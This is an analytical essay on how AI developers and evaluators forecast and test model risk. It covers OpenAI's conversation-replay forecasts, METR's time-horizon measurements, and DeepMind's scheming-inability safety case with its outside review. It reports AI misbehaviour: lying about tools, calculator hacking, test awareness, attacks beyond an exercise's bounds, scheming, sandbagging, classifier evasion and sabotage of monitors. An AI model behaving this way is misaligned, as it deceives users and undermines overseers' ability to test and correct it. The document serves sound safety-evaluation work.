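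The other headline result is a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates across 60 pairs, measured on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of 10 for a true 20 is as wrong as a forecast of 100 for a true 200. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used unchanged as forecasts.

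The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
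| Presenting false facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Against the assumption that nothing changes

The easiest way to forecast how often a new model will show a behaviour is to use the old model's rate. Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would be more accurate, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two forecasts were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

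The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, so the most common behaviours affect it most. The simulation scored worse because of one of these behaviours. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would present false facts far less often than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 did so more often. The simulation would have been ahead without that behaviour, but much further behind without lying about tools, which it forecast very well. Twenty behaviours from one release are too few to settle which forecast is better.

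The researchers also found two mistakes in their comparison data after they had seen the outcomes. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and they had miscalculated the estimates from the older tests. Both mistakes favoured the simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage over the older tests in predicting rates from 0.006 to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues caution against treating that advantage as confirmed.

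They point out that the simulation predicted better than the old rates did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison includes only cases where "nothing changes" was wrong, and a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be. The simulation did better on only three of the other nine behaviours.

The better argument for replaying conversations is that developers can never tell from the old rates that a new model will behave worse. The rate of lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. A developer with that forecast could have delayed the release or retrained the model.

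The simulation can also falsely reassure a developer. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

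### Imperfect simulation or changed traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because users send different messages to the new model. After the release, the researchers could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the messages are then the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rate comes from the simulation. Comparing that replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, shows the effect of the change in messages. The two factors multiply:

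forecast error = simulation error × traffic error

With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so flaws in the simulation must account for a factor of at least 21 ÷ 2.5, or about eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, and they have since changed it. This is plausible because calculator hacking depends on a browser tool.

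This is good news for the method, because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. A developer can also measure the simulation error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misconduct.

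Traffic still matters, since the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. OpenAI had sampled conversations from long periods, and Williams and colleagues now think the most recent ones would probably work better. They also say that changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks may explain part of the variation.

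### What a replay cannot show

Rare behaviours escape because the sample is finite. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the prediction that no new kind of misconduct would occur in 0.003% of replies or more, about one in 35,000, and the audit of real conversations after release found none. This threshold does not come from the rule of three, which would give 0.0004% for 700,000 replies without a sighting. The researchers assumed that the audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours and kept the total risk of missing one to 5%, or 0.5% each. A behaviour has to occur about 20 times in the sample on average before the chance of seeing fewer than ten drops to 0.5%, and

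20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

The GPT-5.4 forecasts used a smaller sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. By the same standard, it could reveal only behaviours that occur in at least one reply in 10,000. OpenAI's announcement puts the method's practical limit at one message in 200,000, but a sample of 200,000 has a 37% chance of containing no case of a behaviour that rare.

The assumption that an audit will detect anything that appears ten times has had only one real test. Calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misconduct OpenAI knows of in these releases. An audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release, but the behavior was fairly common, and the researchers ran that check in hindsight.

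If a failure occurs in one of every ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias afterwards, much as importance sampling does for a single query. They still want separate tests aimed at catastrophic failures.

Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model. If a new model can do something new, users will bring it new tasks that the replay doesn't include. The researchers warn that their results come from a series of fairly similar models and should not be read as evidence about larger jumps in ability.

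Each replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the new model's answers would shape the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

OpenAI's samples also exclude ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, users who don't allow their data to be used for improving models, the coding tool Codex, and other companies' software that calls the model directly. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, so the missing conversations could well have different rates of harm.

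The check after release also has a weakness, because the same AI grader labels both the replayed and the real replies. If the grader misses some kind of deception in both, the forecast will match the outcome, but both will be too low. The grader relies heavily on the chain of thought to detect misconduct, so it would miss misconduct that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

### Checks by outsiders

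Only a developer has access to its users' conversations. To see how well an outsider could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to two older ChatGPT models if they agreed to have their anonymised chats published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models.

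The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The public-data forecasts correctly identified the better of two models on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a companion post, OpenAI reports a correlation of 0.65 between these forecasts and the real rates. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

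An outside auditor could use such a replay to check whether a developer's published rates are roughly plausible, compare different companies' models on the same conversations, or look for a failure that a new model has introduced. It is too imprecise to confirm a claimed improvement of 20% or 30%. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations came from ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that it works for agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

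### Agents and later releases

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, OpenAI gives this second model the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

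Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. An AI judge saw a task's real and simulated endings side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool model had no extra material and 49.5% when the tool model had all the extra material, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the tool model against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge, so the result may overstate how realistic the simulation is.

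OpenAI has used the method for its releases since then. In the GPT-5.6 card, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged the level acceptable. It also forecast that Sol would more often take actions in coding work that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much, and a forecast that can't be compared with the outcome loses most of its advantage over a conventional test.

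For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. GPT-5.2 could barely tell replayed chats from real ones, but this did not hold for a stronger model doing agent work.

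OpenAI gives two reasons not to worry too much. In cases where neither model mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags. OpenAI also considers the 0.76% less informative than the judge's results, because several models had produced the original tasks. The judge picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. The first reason is stronger, but it covers only awareness that a model writes down, and according to the same card, Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The second reason depends on a judge that was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may notice flaws that Sol doesn't.

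The British institute also tested Astra on security exercises in which AI models simulated every tool and nothing could reach the real internet. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, these figures overstate the danger in real use. But models can be wrong about this. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

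## AI agents given longer tasks than the tests contain

OpenAI can replay a coding task because someone has already given it to an older model. People may give the newest agents longer tasks than any in those records or in the test suites. LILCO's endurance run at Shoreham also fell short in duration, but LILCO could rely on the shape of steel's fatigue curve, and nobody has found an equivalent for AI agents.

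### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating an agent by its *time horizon*, the length of task that the agent is expected to complete half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do many of the tasks, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable time, researchers estimate one. An agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its passes and failures:

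p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitting software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is 50%.

Suppose the fit gives an invented agent a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1. The curve then predicts these success rates:

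| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

If the suite contains no 40-hour tasks, the last row is an extrapolation.

The 4 hours are how long a person would need for the work. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster, so the figure isn't the time an agent can run unattended. It isn't a safety threshold either, because no particular horizon marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

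The horizon also depends on the type of work. In a note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors writes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen.

### The suite runs out of long tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty in its estimates, and the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the times for the others.

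In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long. METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Adding longer tasks solves this problem only briefly. METR estimated that horizons doubled about every 131 days from 2023 on. At that rate they grow about sevenfold in a year, so a suite that is just adequate at 16 hours would need tasks of about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, a year later. Someone has to design each task, make sure a program can score it fairly, and either pay people to do it or guess how long they would take.

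On 20 November METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added some more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the original ones. Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work, but they were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

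### Lower and upper bounds

Airbus bent the A380's wing to show that the wing could carry at least a certain load. A company that wants to use an agent for eight-hour tasks likewise needs a lower bound on what the agent can do. A developer who makes an inability argument, claiming that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, needs an upper bound instead.

Passing the hardest task in a test suite sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. The model might be able to do tasks ten times as long, and the suite would not show it. A suite that gives good evidence of what one generation of models cannot do can therefore give almost none for the next.

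For Mythos Preview, a cautious developer would have to use the upper end of the interval, 55 hours. But METR states in a note on its method that no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the 55-hour figure is an extrapolation that depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Models do fail the judgment tasks in the November update, so the tests again give some upper limit on what models can do. Those failures support a developer's claim that AI can't yet take over this kind of research. They are much weaker evidence about other dangers, since a model may not need good research judgment to break into a computer network.

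### How modelling choices move the result

The same note examines how far the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then METR's top-scoring model at about 12 hours, depended on choices in the analysis. In one experiment, the researcher changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve leaves almost no room for failures on very easy tasks, so even a few flatten the fitted curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

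Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks.

The researcher also calculated that 20% of METR's estimated task lengths were off by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though the researcher could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

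Most of these changes make models look less capable, but they don't give a developer the upper bound that an inability argument needs. The adjusted estimates mostly stayed within METR's wide intervals, and the researcher thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold steps. Difficulty could also level off, or rise unusually steeply, beyond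 the longest task in the suite.

### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

An agent that fails half the time is no use for work in which mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The fitted curve can give a 99% horizon, which for the invented agent is 4 hours × (1 ÷ 0.99 − 1), or about 2.4 minutes. But this figure depends on the very end of the curve, where the logistic shape fits badly.

Measuring an agent's reliability properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, according to a METR author's note. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. METR's entire suite had 228 tasks, from about 80 families of related tasks. Running one task 300 times would not be enough, because the aim is to find the unfamiliar kinds of task that the agent fails.

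The scoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a flawless agent scores 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

### Inferring long tasks from short ones

Evaluators could avoid building very long tasks if they could predict an agent's success rate on them from its success rate on short ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task.

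Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. An early mistake can make later steps harder, for example when an agent misreads a file and bases the next two hours of work on the misreading. An agent can also notice a mistake and repair it. The table compares three invented agents. The first two make an error on 1% of steps, but the second repairs nine errors in ten. The third starts with a 1% error rate that rises steadily to 3% over 100 steps.

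| Agent | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 37% |
| Repairs nine errors in ten | 99% | 90% |
| Error rate rises from 1% to 3% | 90% | 13% |

A ten-step test would identify the agent that repairs its errors, but it would take tens of thousands of runs to tell the other two apart, even though one of them succeeds almost three times as often as the other over 100 steps.

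*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026), a position paper, proposes a way to measure this effect. An evaluator splits a long task into stages and tests the agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct version of the earlier work. The evaluator multiplies the stage success rates to predict the success rate for the whole task, then compares the prediction with the agent's actual success rate when it does the whole task in one run. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate.

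In Peng and colleagues' example, an agent makes four repairs to a program and succeeds at each with probability 80%, so its predicted success rate on the whole task is 0.8^4, or 41%. If it completes the whole task only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.41, meaning that the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it recovers from errors. An evaluator can't determine the cause from the residual alone, and its value depends on how they divide the task. Peng and colleagues ran no experiment and found no published study that carries out the whole procedure.

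In the ChainSWE benchmark, AI agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. The benchmark scores each bug separately, so the drop can't come merely from longer tasks having more steps that must all succeed. In one setting, 318 of the 663 later failures were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when they started from correct code.

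The gap was larger on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones in a software project, but the best score was 38% when they worked through the milestones continuously. Some of that gap could be ordinary compounding, which nobody has checked by multiplying the separate scores along the chain of milestones. On this evidence, a test on short tasks that start from clean code overstates what today's agents can do in long projects, by an amount that varies between projects.

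The gap may be wider still in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Staff choose which jobs to hand over, so these figures don't measure ability cleanly, but they are a good reason not to delegate 16 hours of work just because a model has a 16-hour horizon. In an inability argument, tests that overstate the model's ability err on the safe side, as long as they are hard enough for it to fail some of them.

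### Agents left running for two weeks

Some agents, such as those that answer a company's customers around the clock, have no finishing point. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of AI agents for 15 days without a break. The agents could move among more than 40 locations, use over 120 tools, keep diaries and vote on rules. Proposals passed with 70% support and could have permanent effects, including deleting an agent. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture.

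The towns began with the same roles and rules, but the outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the collapse of the whole population. Agents running a given model also behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent ran that model, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

Each condition had only one town, so the experiment can't separate differences between models from luck. The towns had visibly diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues hope that short records will one day predict long-run outcomes. If they do, a week's test could support some claims about a longer run. Akkil and colleagues haven't yet shown that such predictions work, and most agent benchmarks last only minutes or hours.

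### Judging from inside the company

Because tests do not reliably show the upper limit of an agent's abilities, developers have turned to other evidence. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing. Earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

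From mid-August to late October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speed-up could shorten the time between a model that is safe because it is weak and one that isn't. METR examined Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI assistance probably caused most of the speed-up. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

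Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

Readers can't see most of METR's other evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating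 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

McCandlish's second reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But without the recipe, the public has to trust METR's judgment, whereas Suffolk County's lawyers could challenge each kilowatt in LILCO's figures at Shoreham.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The assessment estimates how fast models are improving, which helps a developer decide how soon its evidence will be out of date, but it doesn't set an upper bound on what any model can do.

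In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. On this view, access helps only if it leads to open evidence from which people can develop standards. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

### Embedded assessors

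Anthropic has since given some evaluators a permanent place inside the company. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR may describe what the company removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. In mid-November OpenAI announced its own agreements with four outside assessors.

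These terms are much better for the public than those of the November assessment, which was a separate project. Their weak point is how broadly Anthropic reads "architecture", because some of the causes of faster progress could count as architecture.

Anthropic has given six independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, an arrangement it compares to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so their silence on a subject should not be taken as reassurance. Still, assessors inside the company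 may be able to watch agents work on its own projects for days at a time, which is much closer to the operating load than a test suite whose longest task takes a person 30 hours.

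## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

LILCO's engine passed its endurance run, which showed that the crankshaft had survived. A developer who makes an inability argument wants the model to fail its tests, and a failure is harder to interpret. The model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the task tests that ability poorly, or because it held back. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, faced this problem in a safety case it published in May 2025.

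The case concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. A scheming coding agent might hide a flaw in the software that monitors it and report the job as finished. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm in this way. They did not try to show that the model had good aims, which is much harder.

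### The argument

The safety case concludes from two premises that the model, as deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from its developers'.

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about one's own circumstances, such as where one's settings are stored.
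2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

To support its claim that a model would need stealth to do harm from inside the company, DeepMind considered three ways it might do so: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people's decisions. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI agent watched at least as closely as staff would need the same exceptional skill to succeed. To support the need for situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus.

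The words "at least one" make the case easier to satisfy than it may appear. Suppose a model has both abilities, and each of the two sets of tests has an independent 10% chance of missing the ability it looks for. The case will wrongly clear the model 19% of the time if failing either set is enough, but 1% of the time if the model has to fail both.

DeepMind itself listed many of the argument's weaknesses. An agent might not need much stealth if it worked too fast for people to follow, or if its code was too advanced for them to understand. Commercial pressure might lead the company to watch agents less closely than it watches its staff. The tests might be too narrow, and only a few people had taken them for comparison. DeepMind nevertheless expected the case to hold for the near future.

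### Sixteen tests

Five tests measured stealth. The table describes them, with the weight that outside reviewers later gave to each.

| Stealth test | What the model has to do | Value as evidence of inability |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Delete or alter the traces of a forbidden act and avoid later detection | Good |
| Classifier evasion | Phrase prohibited content so that an automatic monitor misses it | Good |
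| Strategic rule breaking | Answer customer-support tickets faster by breaking rules, despite occasional checks | Limited, because a poor planner would also fail |
| Oversight pattern | Exploit a pattern in how it is supervised | Weak evidence against inability |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person towards a bad decision unnoticed | Weak evidence against inability |

In tests of decision sabotage, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. This counts against a claim that the models are unable to scheme, although the test measures persuasion more than stealth.

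The other eleven tests measured situational awareness. In one, called Max Tokens, the agent's task requires writing more text at a time than its settings allow. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its own settings file.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tasks overall and failed many of the situational-awareness tasks. DeepMind reran the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, making 50 attempts at each. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the 2.5 models, but it did better on two situational-awareness tests and much worse on the oversight-pattern test.

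The inability argument affected how DeepMind interpreted other evidence about Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model did not have enough stealth and situational awareness. A safety case used to interpret other evidence has to meet a higher standard than a research exercise.

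Phuong and colleagues limited the case to immediate successors within four months. That period had ended by the end of 2025, so later models depend on their own tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reported gains on its tests of misalignment and AI research but called the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release. Google did not publish detailed results, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came.

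### The external review

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, examines the 2025 case in detail. The six external reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

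The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another, and noted their doubts. They then drew up a model of the system, listed ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and searched each step for defeaters. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach safety engineers recommend to counter the developer's bias.

The reviewers lacked much of the information they needed. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. They also could not tell whether the safety case had supported a decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research, though the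 model's documentation cited it. They held the case to the standard of a release decision anyway. That may have been harsh on the original paper, but the standard is reasonable because DeepMind later used the argument for Gemini 3 Pro.

The reviewers also attacked the comparison with employees. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Nobody had hidden anything, and the single bad change had passed through ordinary controls. The reviewers' other main example, a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their $1 billion threshold.

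The 2024 CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate sabotage, but a saboteur with the same access could presumably do as much damage as a careless engineer. An AI agent that proposes thousands of changes also has many more chances than a human engineer to get a harmful one accepted.

Some routes to harm need neither stealth nor situational awareness. An engineer might give an agent too much access by mistake, or accept a faulty change to a critical system without understanding it. A misaligned model might also weaken the tests and monitors that the company will use on its successor, causing harm months later. The reviewers thought this sabotage would require situational awareness but not exceptional stealth, because people could not carefully check so much AI-written code.

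They judged the test results more favourably, finding moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities as the tests measured them, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

### The first counter-case

A *counter-case* is a structured argument that a safety case has not established its conclusion. The reviewers wrote three, and the first challenges the use of test results to show inability. They raised six objections and argued that any one of them, if strong enough, would defeat the claim.

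They began with *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. A model that recognised a test and wanted to seem harmless could fail on purpose. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility but had neither taken measures against it nor estimated how much it might matter. DeepMind's reasoning is also circular, because a model needs situational awareness to sandbag, and DeepMind was using the same test results to show that the model lacked it.

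This shows only that sandbagging is possible. A sandbagging model would have to hold back consistently over many attempts, and its written reasoning might reveal this. DeepMind found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible, so searching the failed attempts for signs of deliberate failure would be a natural check. The check would not be conclusive, since a model's written reasoning may leave out the relevant parts.

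The next objection was that the situational-awareness tests were narrow. DeepMind described situational awareness as including knowing facts about language models, using those facts, and seeking new information, but it never defined the basic level of this ability or argued that the tests covered all three parts. Nearly every test put an agent on a Linux computer with access to its settings. Each test ran in a single session, so it could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks of work.

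The eleven tests also overlapped. Nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If a model with the ability still fails any one test 30% of the time, its chance of failing eleven independent tests is about one in 560,000, but its chance of failing three is about one in 37. Of the five stealth tests, only two gave meaningful support.

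Another objection was that no known method of testing behaviour alone can show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is as low as about one in a billion, the level safety engineers often want. DeepMind's tests will also stop working at some point, because a model with enough stealth will by definition defeat a test of stealth, and DeepMind gave no way to tell when this has happened. Falling short of the one-in-a-billion standard does not show that the tests are useless, but it does rule out relying on them alone.

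The reviewers added that the tests measure a model's actions but not its awareness. A model that leaves its settings alone may not have noticed the limit, may have noticed it and chosen not to interfere, or may be bad at using the tools. DeepMind also gave no argument that behavioural tests are sufficient without other types of evidence. Engineers in other industries combine them with design analysis, records of past operation and checks on how the manufacturer works.

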